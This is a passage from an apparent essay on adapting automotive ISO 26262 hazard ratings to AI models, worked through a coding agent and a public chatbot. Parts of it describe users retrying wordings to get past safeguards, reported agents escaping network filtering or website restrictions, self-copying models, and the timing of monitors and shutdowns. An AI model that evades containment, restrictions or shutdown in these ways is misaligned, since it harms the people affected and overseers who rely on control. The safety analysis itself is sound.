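Changing the kinds of harm that count is easier than changing the scale, and researchers at OpenAI did it several years ago. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, analysed Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. They judged the standard severity definitions insufficient for language models and wrote four categories of their own:

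| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential errors affecting many people; reversible significant environmental damage |
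| 3, Major | Injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage |
| 4, Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

The four categories follow the pattern of MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) later recommended that standard as a basis for AI risk frameworks and defined safety as protecting lives, the natural environment or monetary assets. Under this kind of definition, example A is no longer excluded just because nobody is injured.

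The categories don't help with example B, because a single death already falls in the top category. Khlaaf and colleagues also list "direct harm" as catastrophic without setting a minimum size, and they define it to include emotional injury and property damage. Taken literally, this puts minor property damage in the same category as a death, which they presumably did not intend.

To rate a hazard, they paired its category with a letter for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and looked up the pair in a decision table. One hazard was that Codex might repeat and extend the bugs in a programmer's code, producing software that compromised its users' security. They rated it 2B, which means "stop operations and rectify immediately". Safeguards such as code-scanning tools and targeted training lowered the rating to 2C, which leaves the decision to senior management. Another hazard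 was that Codex might help malicious groups build weapons or aerospace systems. Because the model could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks, they rated this hazard 1E, which is acceptable after a management review.

So a catastrophic hazard can be acceptable under this method if it is improbable enough, as in the automotive table. The 1E rating also depended entirely on what Codex could do in 2022, and the team warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced. A current coding agent can work across whole repositories, so it would need a new rating.

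### When severity has no limit

Feakins and colleagues point out a problem that extra severity classes cannot fix. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, its severity would appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so a model with a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity would carry the same risk as one with a one-in-a-billion chance. No safeguard could lower that risk without eliminating the possibility of catastrophe.

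Their answer is to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that underpins safety regulation in Britain. A company keeps reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, and may then decide to go ahead. Khlaaf and colleagues had recommended the same principle for choosing safeguards for Codex.

ALARP is attractive for hazards already at ASIL D because it requires developers to keep reducing risk even though there is no higher level. But it doesn't solve the problem of infinite severity. If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever or never deploy.

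The principle works if severity is finite. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an event with 10,000 deaths from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. It saves 0.9 lives a year on average, and the developer can compare that with its cost. If the event would kill a million people, the same safeguard saves 90 lives a year and justifies spending a hundred times as much. This calculation requires probability estimates, which a HARA avoids.

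The extended scale keeps severity finite, with the death of everyone alive, about eight billion people, rated S12, nine classes above a single death. This rating leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and some people think the loss of those future lives is most of what makes extinction bad. The scale also has no class for a catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but few people die.

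ALARP usually also includes an upper limit on risk. In the Federal Railroad Administration's chart, the ALARP region lies between the risks marked acceptable and those marked unacceptable. Without such a limit, a developer could do everything practicable to reduce risk, still face a substantial chance of a catastrophe, and deploy anyway. Feakins and colleagues leave regulators, users and developers to decide how much residual risk to tolerate. The invented safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a limit, but only as an illustration.

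### Rating the two examples

Example A is S0 on the automotive scale if the company sells payroll software, and S3 if it sells software for devices such as infusion pumps. The company knows which it sells, so this part of the rating is straightforward. Including financial losses makes the rating harder. A loss of $460 million, the size of Knight Capital's, is equivalent to about five deaths at the rate implied by OpenAI's threshold, 23 at California's and 460 at Clymer and colleagues', so it could be S3, S4 or S5 depending on the rate. In the categories for Codex, an agent that destroyed a customer's whole system would probably count as catastrophic, and one that introduced errors affecting many customers as critical.

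Example B is S3 on the automotive scale and category 1 on the Codex scale, but neither rating measures how many people would die. As a rough guide to the upper range, a pre-Covid-19 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* put the possible toll of a flu pandemic at 20,000 to 750,000 additional deaths in the UK, which is S7 to S8. For any exposure and controllability above zero, the level is D at S8 and at least C at S7. A pathogen that did not spread from person to person might kill far fewer people, which could lower the class to S4 or even S3.

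It is also hard to choose one class for an event with such a wide range of outcomes. The automotive definition of S3 requires more than a 10% chance of an injury in the two worst grades. Suppose that an attacker who gets real help from the model has a 5% chance of killing a million people and otherwise harms nobody. No injury reaches the 10% threshold, so a literal reading would put the event below S2. This rule discards little in a car, where the unlikely outcomes are not thousands of times worse than the likely ones, but in this example it discards all the harm. An analyst could instead use the average, which is 50,000 deaths and gives S7, but would then need a credible estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

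## What does exposure mean without a fixed operating domain?

To rate a car's exposure to a dangerous situation, analysts need to know which situations people drive in and how much of all driving each one accounts for. ISO (2018) asks for a representative sample of situations from the markets where the car will be sold. Car makers can produce one because roads, weather and driving habits are familiar and change slowly. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no comparable list, so it is unclear what to count.

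### The exposure classes

Analysts can measure exposure by time or by frequency. Each class is roughly ten times as probable as the one below it.

| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency | Example, rated by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | No figure given | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | Driving down a mountain pass with the engine off |
| E2 | Less than 1% | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers | Snow and ice on the road |
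| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver | Wet road |
| E4 | More than 10% | Almost every drive | Motorway |

An aeroplane landing on the motorway is an example of E0.

The two scales can give different ratings. Snow and ice are E2 by time but E3 by frequency. Frequency is the better measure when a fault is already present and does harm soon after the situation begins. For devices that act only on demand, such as airbags, ISO approximates the exposure from an unnoticed failure as σ × T, where σ is the rate at which the dangerous situation (a crash) occurs and T is how long the failure goes unnoticed. The approximation holds while σ × T is small. The formula also suits hidden flaws in AI models. A flaw that goes unnoticed for ten times as long has about ten times the exposure, which is one class higher.

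Analysts could lower an exposure class by dividing a situation into smaller ones. Suppose 12% of driving takes place on wet motorways, which is E4. An analyst who splits this into 20 kinds of wet motorway, each with 0.6% of driving, rates each one E2. A fault rated S3 and C3 then falls from ASIL D to ASIL B, although the car is no safer. ISO therefore requires analysts to ensure that the level of detail does not lower the ASIL inappropriately, and suggests grouping similar situations together.

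ISO also forbids analysts to consider how many vehicles have the item. A car maker that fits it to only a few of its cars has to rate exposure as if every car had it.

Exposure ratings depend heavily on what the vehicle is for. ISO rates driving on a construction site E1 for a long-haul lorry, E2 for a delivery lorry and E4 for a working vehicle such as a dumper truck. Designers of self-driving cars formally define the intended operating conditions as an operational design domain (ODD). *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) gives the usual definition, which comes from the engineering body SAE. It covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what the model will be used for, so it lacks the information that separates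 the long-haul lorry's E1 from the dumper truck's E4.

### One in ten million, a thousand times a day

Suppose a billion people each send a chatbot ten prompts a day, and one prompt in ten million comes from somebody who could do serious harm with the answer. If each user counts as a driver, the average user is in this situation about once in 2,700 years, far less often than E1's upper limit of once a year. But the service receives ten billion prompts a day, so the situation arises a thousand times daily.

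The developer might even argue for no ASIL. ISO allows QM for an S3, C3 event if several unlikely situations have to combine and the combination is rarer than E1. One example is a crash that sets off the airbag and leaves the car partly in water with its high-voltage system partially exposed. In example B, one person must have the intent, skill and material to make a biological weapon, which superficially resembles the same kind of coincidence.

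Leaving out fleet size makes sense for cars because the people at risk are mostly in or near the vehicle. If a maker sells ten times as many cars, about ten times as many people face the risk, though each person's risk stays much the same. But someone who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon endangers people who may never have used the chatbot, so ten times as many users could mean roughly ten times the danger to the same public.

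Analysts could instead count how often the situation arises anywhere in the service. A situation that arises a thousand times a day would then be E4. In a service this large, almost every situation would be E4, so exposure would hardly distinguish one hazard from another. Even a situation that occurs in one prompt out of 300 billion would arise about once a month, which is E3.

Counting exposure across the whole service separates large deployments from small ones. In example A, a coding agent inside one software company might handle 2,000 tasks a day, and would meet a one-in-ten-million situation about once in 14 years. That frequency is rated E1, and this time the low rating is fair. But a developer could abuse the method by rating a small trial and then expanding it, or by splitting one large service into many small ones. A standard that used this method would have to require a new rating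 whenever use grew tenfold, and treat services that run the same model as one service.

### Users who look for the dangerous situation

Exposure also assumes that the situation and the fault arise independently. Suppose a car's stability control is broken 1% of the time the car is operating, and the car is on ice 1% of that time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.01% of the time. But if the driver wants to crash and can find ice whenever the stability control breaks, the two could coincide up to 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

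People who misuse chatbots behave like that driver, because they can try many wordings until one gets past the safeguards. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of working, and attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, even though success per prompt is rare. Once a wording works, other people can copy it, so the flaw itself makes the dangerous situation more common, whereas faulty stability control in a car does not make ice more common.

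ISO does include reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as driving too close to the car in front. Drivers who do this are careless or impatient, but they are not searching for a fault, so they do it at a fairly stable rate. The equivalent in Example A is an engineer in a hurry who gives the agent wider access than company policy allows. The company can find out how often that happens and include it in the rating.

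Khlaaf argues that safety assessments can also cover malicious use, because a security threat can count as a type of hazard. This helps an analyst list example B as a hazard, but not choose its exposure class. She leaves likelihood estimation outside the scope of her paper and calls for new methods from machine learning and social science.

An analyst could avoid the estimate by assuming that an attacker is always present, which makes exposure E4 for every deliberate misuse. This assumption is cautious and hard to manipulate, but it gives a service open to anyone the same exposure rating as one open to 50 vetted biologists. A developer that restricted access would therefore get no credit for doing so in the exposure rating.

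### What usage records can measure

Car makers have begun to replace judgement about exposure with data. *Classification of the probability of exposure to hazardous scenarios according to ISO26262* (de Oliveira, dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ford engineers in Brazil did this with readings from internet-connected cars. They measured how much of the driving by 17,870 electrified vehicles over four months took place with the battery at 2% or less. Engineers had judged this situation to be E2, but the data put it in E1. (The team set the boundary of E1 at 0.1% of driving time, where the standard gives no figure.) They also counted trips at 52 mph or more with badly under-inflated tyres, using nine months of data from 678 cars. The average was 2.81 trips per car per year, which is E2, the same rating some engineers had given.

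A chatbot provider may hold far more records than this. It could sort a sample of conversations by topic to estimate, for example, what share concerns programming or health. Those shares would be a sound basis for assigning exposure classes to common situations.

Rare situations are much harder to measure. Suppose a provider examines a million randomly chosen prompts and finds no request for help with a weapon. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, which is up to 30,000 requests a day if the provider receives ten billion prompts a day.

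Searching every prompt automatically would not solve the problem. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 10,000 would produce a million false alarms a day. Even if it also caught all 1,000 dangerous prompts in the earlier example, only about one flagged prompt in 1,000 would be dangerous, and someone would have to pick out the dangerous ones before they could be counted.

The user's intent is the hardest part to determine, because the text of a prompt may not reveal what they plan to do with the answer, whereas a sensor can read a car's battery level. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a user asking a model to rewrite a text. A safeguard may be unable to tell whether the user is polishing their English or plagiarizing. Similarly, a virology student and an attacker could ask the same question in the same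 words.

Data can also help define the operating domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and altitude. They place a bell-shaped function around each point, combine the functions, and count a new condition as inside the domain if the combined function's value there is above a threshold. They tested this on artificial data and on an aviation case.

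The method needs numerical inputs, so a developer would first have to use another model to turn prompts into coordinates. Christensen and colleagues excluded learned detectors from their method because each would need its own training, assurance and ODD. A domain built from past prompts would also be a poor guide to what attackers will try next.

### A separate assessment for each application

Khlaaf proposes to give AI systems the operating domain they lack. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. In the same way, she argues, a developer that wants to deploy a general model in many fields should carry out a risk assessment for each intended use. It would describe the domain under five headings:

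- the application, such as law, finance or human health
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics of the people affected, such as race or disability
- the assets at stake, such as data, money or equipment

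Analysts then consider the headings together to find hazards that arise from their interaction. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the application is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training images for a skin cancer classifier do not properly represent some groups, so the classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin.

This works well for example A, where the application is software development at one company, the users are its engineers and the assets are its repositories. The company can measure how much of the agent's work involves each repository.

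For example B, the approach gives far too many domains. Khlaaf lists 17 sample applications, and public chat could involve all of them. Her other four headings have 8, 6, 19 and 7 main entries, so choosing one from each gives 6,384 combinations for a single application. Most would be irrelevant, but the Volpe analysts needed only 14 situations for steering. A list this detailed would also make it easier to lower exposure by splitting situations. Attackers can also appear outside the domain where the developer expects them, since a person seeking a weapon can pose as a student and be classed under education.

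Even a clearly defined domain may not match what the model can handle. Ryan and McDermid argue that people describe a domain in human terms, such as fog or road markings, but a machine learning model processes arrays of numbers and may fail in cases that look easy to a person. In their example, an image recognition model labelled street art on a building as a bus. They propose probing a trained model to find its actual domain and then designing safeguards for the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is. The company in example A should therefore not assume that its agent is safe on every repository of a familiar kind.

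### Supplying a model with assumptions of use

Frontier developers mostly assess the model, not its applications. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this upstream safety. It includes testing whether a model could help make a bioweapon or could evade human control. Downstream safety, the traditional engineering approach, assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

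The difference affects how to read test results. Downstream engineers might aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to bypass frontier models' safeguards have had success rates in the tens of percent. They add that whether such rates are acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream assessments largely lack. Tests measure how a model responds to a given kind of prompt, but not how often users will send one.

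Car suppliers face a milder version of this problem, because they often design a part before they know which car it will go into. ISO 26262 lets them develop it as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the car maker checks that they hold. Chip makers publish such assumptions. For example, neutrons from cosmic rays can corrupt memory, so Texas Instruments calculates safety figures for a chip assuming the neutron flux at sea level in New York City. A car maker with customers in the mountains can see that this assumption fails and redo the calculation.

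A model developer could do the same for example A. The developer might assume that only employees use the agent, that the agent cannot delete backups, and that it has write access to customer software for at most two hours a week. The software company could verify all three. ISO already requires analysts to record assumptions that affect an ASIL and to validate them once the whole item is in the vehicle.

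McDermid and colleagues doubt that the approach works well even for cars. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a car maker could fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or to the rear wheels only. The supplier had to consider every arrangement, which was more complex than analysing one actual design. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor. Its developer could make the analysis manageable by narrowing the assumptions, but each restriction would exclude some customers.

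Assumptions of use can go wrong, as in Example B, where the developer would have to assume that no user is trying to build a weapon. That assumption would reduce exposure to zero in the safety case, but nobody could validate it.

### Dividing the domain into smaller ones

Bloomfield and Rushby propose splitting a vehicle's operating domain into "micro-ODDs", each with its own backup guard. A guard is a simple system, built by conventional methods, that can override the AI. In heavy traffic, the guard might use a forward-looking radar to trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras that look further ahead and reduce the car's speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard. The scheme depends on this detector, so engineers must be able to show that it works. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

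Micro-ODDs come from work on vehicles, but they also fit example A well. The company could define one micro-ODD for reading code, another for editing a test copy and a third for changing software that customers run. Its access control system already records which repository the agent is using, so it can serve as the detector. In the third micro-ODD, a guard could block all deletions. When the company rates exposure to a hazard, it should still add up the exposure from every micro-ODD that shares that hazard. Otherwise, splitting the domain will artificially lower the rating.

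In example B, the useful division is between people with harmless purposes and people with harmful ones. A detector would have to infer intent from text, which is the same problem that already prevents us from measuring exposure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into guards cannot give assurance for a general-purpose tool, largely because applying the rules correctly requires knowing the context.

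Bloomfield and Rushby do see a benefit in narrower products. A system that gives medical advice does not need to send its underlying model requests about making chemical weapons, so its designers can make such requests impossible. This removes the hazard from that product but not from a general chat service offered alongside it. They also point out that a general-purpose model will face more demands than any single application, and suggest that it should perhaps meet a higher standard of assurance, even though that is harder to achieve.

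### Who would enforce the limits?

The most direct remedy is to write a safety case for a single deployment with named users, tools and permissions. The limit has to be more precise than "internal deployment" in Google DeepMind's scheming case, which the outside reviewers could read in two ways. Somebody also has to notice when the deployment goes beyond the limit. The company in example A can do this itself because it controls the agent's accounts and permissions. The developer in example B can suspend accounts, but if the stated domain is any task by any member of the public, no use falls outside it.

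Regulators could enforce some limits from outside. McDermid and colleagues cite Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which would be responsible for AI that plans voyages but has neither the legal powers nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. They suggest national AI regulators should handle direct uses of general-purpose models and advise the specialist agencies. The national regulator would then handle Example B.

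*Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) proposes using operating domains and explicit restrictions on use to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft. Under the draft as the paper describes it, national authorities could restrict, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules.

A recall would achieve little for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. People who already have copies can keep them, run them without sending the developer any records, and remove restrictions. A licence that permits only coding would be an assumption of use that nobody can check. The developer therefore has no good basis for claiming low exposure. When the class is in doubt, ISO advises choosing the higher one, which here means assuming that people will use the model for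 anything it can do. A company that runs an open-weight coding agent on its own network can still set and enforce an operating domain for that deployment.

### Rating the two examples

Example A gets an exposure class from the company's own logs. Suppose the company makes software for infusion pumps, so severity is S3, and nobody could catch a bad change in time, so controllability is C3. The dangerous situation is the agent having write access to the code that runs on the pumps. If the agent has this access for 30% of its working time, exposure is E4 and the level is ASIL D. At 5%, exposure is E3 and the level is ASIL C. If the company grants access only for emergency fixes that take up less than 1% of the time, exposure is E2 and the level is ASIL B. The company may count its access controls when it rates exposure if they are outside the item and sufficiently independent of the agent, but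 it then has to confirm that they work.

Those figures suit a destructive change, which does harm at once. An insecure change might stay in the pump software for months before anything triggers it, so the σ × T formula suits this hazard better, with T as the time until somebody finds the flaw. Regular security reviews could reduce T, but shorter access hours would not.

The exposure class for example B depends on what the analyst counts. The table assumes that nobody could control the event (C3). It uses the extended severity scale, on which S4 means 10 to 99 deaths and S7 means 10,000 to 99,999.

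| What the analyst counts | Exposure | Level at S3 | Level at S4 | Level at S7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the situation seems incredible | E0 | No ASIL | No ASIL | No ASIL |
| How often an average user is in the situation | E1 | A | B | D |
| How often a capable attacker uses the service, if less than once a year | E1 | A | B | D |
| How often anyone asks the service for help with a weapon, if daily | E4 | D | D | D |
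| Nothing, because the analyst assumes an attacker is present | E4 | D | D | D |

Exposure is hard to rate even when counted across the whole service, because requests for help with a weapon may be common while people able to act on the answer are very rare. No usage data reliably separate the two, so E4 is the cautious choice. For a pathogen that could kill tens of thousands, E1 and E4 give the same integrity level, and only E0 would lower it. A standard for AI could reserve E0 for accidents and natural events, so that no developer could apply it to deliberate acts.

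## Who is in control when a general-purpose model does harm?

Controllability is the part of the automotive rating that depends on how people react. ISO 26262 classifies it by the share of drivers or other people at risk who could avoid the harm. An event is C1 if at least 99% could, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. C3 therefore covers both a fault that 85% of drivers could handle and one that nobody could. A chatbot or coding agent has no driver, so its developer has to decide whose reactions count before rating anything.

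### How engineers test drivers

Engineers can measure controllability by deliberately causing a fault while someone drives and recording what the driver does. The standard's guidance accepts a test in which all 20 drivers cope as a basic indication of C2, which requires that at least 90% of drivers can cope. With 95% confidence, though, that result shows only that about 86% would. Showing 90% at the same confidence takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing the 99% required for C1 takes 299, so C1 ratings tend to rest on expert judgement.

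Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, describe tests of an electric motor that fits inside a car's wheel. If one motor fails, the car pulls to one side. They triggered such faults in 89 test runs, and the drivers' reaction times were broadly those of a reflex, at under half a second. In one run, the driver began to correct the steering about 0.2 seconds after the fault and had finished by about 0.5 seconds. Earlier studies had found similarly quick reactions to gusts of wind.

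Emergency braking is much less dependable, with reaction times ranging from 0.32 seconds to more than four seconds. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that people do well when they have a learned, automatic response to what they see or feel. Without one, they may freeze or do the wrong thing, and after the first half-second nobody can be sure what they will do.

People who oversee AI can seldom rely on reflexes, as a driver does when the steering wheel pulls to one side. An engineer reading a faulty change to a program has to work out that something is wrong.

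### Cars without drivers

Self-driving cars raised the same problem first. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general once a car drives itself, because the person inside may be blind, untrained or otherwise unable to take over. Most of the car's safety goals then get high ASILs. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that some hazards get different ASILs at different levels of automation. They also treated a driver who stops paying attention while the car steers as possible foreseeable misuse.

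Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two substitutes for the driver's reaction. Transferability, from T0 (best) to T3, measures how dependably the car can hand over to a backup that brings it to a safe stop in time. Predictability, from P0 (best) to P3, measures how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. The combined class is

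C = min(3, T + penalty),

where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with a reliable but limited backup (T1) and clear behaviour (P1) comes out at C1. If pedestrians in some places cannot tell what it is about to do (P2), it comes out at C2. Shinde and colleagues offer this as supporting evidence for the official class, not as a replacement, and describe the formula as one of several reasonable choices.

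They also compare the backup the designers claimed with the one that tests support in a given setting. For example, the hard shoulder may be blocked when a car is supposed to pull onto it. If the tested class is two or more steps worse than the claimed one, they treat the claim as invalid for that setting. AI developers could use the same comparison for automatic shutdown systems.

### Who takes the driver's place?

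A driver chooses the route, watches the road and works the brakes, but in an AI deployment different people may do the equivalent jobs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* distinguishes whoever sets the system's task, whoever examines its output or alerts, and whoever has the authority to block an action or take the system offline. Each handover between them takes time, and the person who notices a problem may have no power to stop it.

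In example A, the coding agent inside one software company, the engineer who gives the agent a task is the obvious driver. OpenAI has built a monitor for long-running models that gives the user this role. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. A colleague who reviews the agent's changes could also count as a driver.

Example B has no such person. The user of the public chat model is the attacker, so anything that gives him more control makes matters worse. No reviewer reads the answer before he does. The developer can suspend his account, but only after it finds out what he is doing. His victims may never have used the model and get no warning from it.

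A car's driver is usually in danger too, so ISO 26262 rarely has to separate the person in control from the person at risk. With AI, they are different people. If example A's company makes software for infusion pumps, the people at risk are patients, who can do almost nothing about a wrong dose. If the controllability rating counted only what people at risk could do to avoid harm, nearly every serious AI hazard would be rated C3.

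It seems more useful to count anyone outside the item who could step in, since the standard already allows for external measures. But the analyst then has to say how capable that person is. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that a rating for average drivers requires a definition of the average driver. Driving licences set a minimum level of ability, but no licence is required to supervise a coding agent. The company in example A can define the average reviewer as one of its own engineers and test them.

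### Does autonomy measure controllability?

Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, avoid the question of who the driver is by rating how independently the model works. Their LLM Risk Assessment Framework, meant for engineering organisations, has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Assisted | Improves the user's own input | Keep full control of the outcome |
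| 1, Guided | Suggests actions or alternatives | Approve each one before it takes effect |
| 2, Supervised | Carries out defined tasks by itself | Watch and intervene |
| 3, Fully automated | Acts and decides by itself | Use the output without checking it |

The analyst combines the autonomy level with a low, medium or high impact to get one of four risk levels. Otten and colleagues say that impact mainly corresponds to severity in ISO 26262 and that autonomy reflects controllability. They do not convert the autonomy levels into controllability (C) classes, but the obvious conversion would run from C0 for Assisted to C3 for Fully automated.

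One of Otten and colleagues' examples shows where that conversion goes wrong. People with little legal training describe a situation to a model, which decides whether a particular law applies. They rate this use Fully automated because the users cannot tell whether the answer is right. That is a sensible judgement of controllability, but a lawyer could use the same software as a Guided assistant. The software is equally autonomous in both cases, because only the user's knowledge differs.

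Their other example is a tool that checks engineering requirements and proposes better wording. They rate it Guided and low risk, arguing that an engineer approves every change and so detects any deviation immediately. But approval only shows that the engineer had a chance to notice an error. To claim C1, the company would need evidence that engineers do notice errors 99% of the time.

The framework also leaves out whether anyone can undo the damage, so an agent's autonomy level can suggest the opposite of how controllable it is. A Fully automated agent that works overnight on a disposable copy of the code is easy to control, because an engineer can throw the copy away in the morning. A Supervised agent with access to a live database may be C3, because it can delete the database in one command even with its supervisor watching.

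Example B fails the test most clearly. A chat model that answers questions is Assisted or Guided, with the human in charge, so the conversion would give C0 or C1 to an attack its victims cannot avoid. Otten and colleagues did not design the framework to account for malicious users. A company can use it to quickly find which of its applications need a closer look, but not to assign the controllability class.

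### How much time is there?

Car engineers work with a fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A person or system has to detect the fault, decide what to do and complete the response within that interval. Ellims and Monkhouse think a second or more is too long for many faults in the parts that drive the wheels.

The time between an AI's failure and the resulting harm has no typical length. An agent can destroy a database in a second or two. Faulty code at Knight Capital, which did not come from an AI, lost the firm about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. A wrong dose calculation may sit in pump software for months before something triggers it. Months could also pass between a chatbot's answer and a biological attack that uses it. A long interval helps people prevent the harm only if someone knows that the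 failure has occurred.

In an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, stopping an AI agent took much longer than detecting the problem. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after its first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. By the test that Shinde and colleagues propose, OpenAI's actual backup was much worse than the one it claimed.

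OpenAI has since built a faster one. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it could halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks all research work that involves running a model. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), the system halts a job by refusing its next request to run the model, which can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions must first expire. If the system fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all such requests by default.

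The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. With the same alert and human response as in September, the agent would still have been online for nearly 16 minutes. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, 35 seconds would cost about $6 million and 16 minutes about $160 million. Faster detection would now reduce the loss far more than a faster halt would. Stopping the output also does not undo what the model has already done or stop any program it has left running elsewhere.

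The figure applies to neither running example, because the system covers OpenAI's research. 凤凰网 reports that services for customers have separate arrangements for taking a model offline. According to OpenAI's instructions for developers, its automatic stopping of misaligned behaviour covers only some of the ways customers can connect to its models. The company in example A would need to find out how its agent connects, then time a shutdown.

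Outsiders may learn of a problem much later than the developer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, but if it had, those patients would have lost about three months in which to protect themselves.

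| What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|
| Driver began to correct the steering after a wheel motor fault | About 0.2 seconds |
| OpenAI's new system halts a research job, counted from the decision | Up to 35 seconds |
| Alert about the agent that got online in September 2026 | About 12 minutes |
| Knight Capital's faulty orders | 45 minutes |
| OpenAI staff stopped that agent, counted from the alert | About 2.5 hours |
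| Australian authorities learned of the June incident | About 3 months |

### Models that nobody can switch off

Even a company that runs its own model may struggle to shut it down everywhere. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, built so that no single failure takes them offline, and that one company may not control all of the centres.

If a hosted model proves dangerous, its developer can block certain requests or withdraw the model within hours. The developer of an open-weight model cannot halt copies that people have already downloaded, so it can intervene only before release. For misuse of open weights, an analyst should therefore give the developer no credit for controllability, however well it monitors its own services. The same would be true of stolen weights, or of a model that copied itself to outside computers, which the reviewers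 of Google DeepMind's case considered significantly harder to shut down.

Open weights do not make example A harder to control. If the software company runs an open-weight agent on its own servers, its staff can switch off the servers without depending on an outside supplier.

### How well do people catch AI errors?

Experiments have found that people often miss an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

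In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of those who worked without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The consultants had enough information to see that the model was wrong.

None of these groups reaches the 90% required for C2, but the experiments do not settle the rating for a coding agent. Although the researchers chose cases where the AI was wrong, as a controllability test should, the participants had no equivalent of the automated tests that software engineers run before releasing a change. The models were also much weaker than today's. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the mistakes left for reviewers may be the hardest to spot. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that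 frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Reviewers may also get worse with time. The team that examined Google DeepMind's case describes how users give a model more freedom and check it less after it does good work. The team considered this highly plausible wherever oversight is not robust, but had no experiment showing how fast it happens. By analogy with Brewer and colleagues' inattentive driver, an analyst could treat a reviewer who approves changes without reading them as foreseeable misuse.

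A software company could measure controllability much as car makers do. It would insert known faults into some of the agent's changes, without telling the reviewers which changes had them, and count how many faults they caught in time. By the same statistics as for drivers, 29 catches without a miss would support C2. If the reviewers missed one fault, the company would need 46 trials. The faults would have to go to many different reviewers, because 29 catches by one careful engineer are weak evidence about her colleagues. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model. The test would still not cover kinds of fault that nobody at the company had thought of.

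### Why filters and monitors earn no credit

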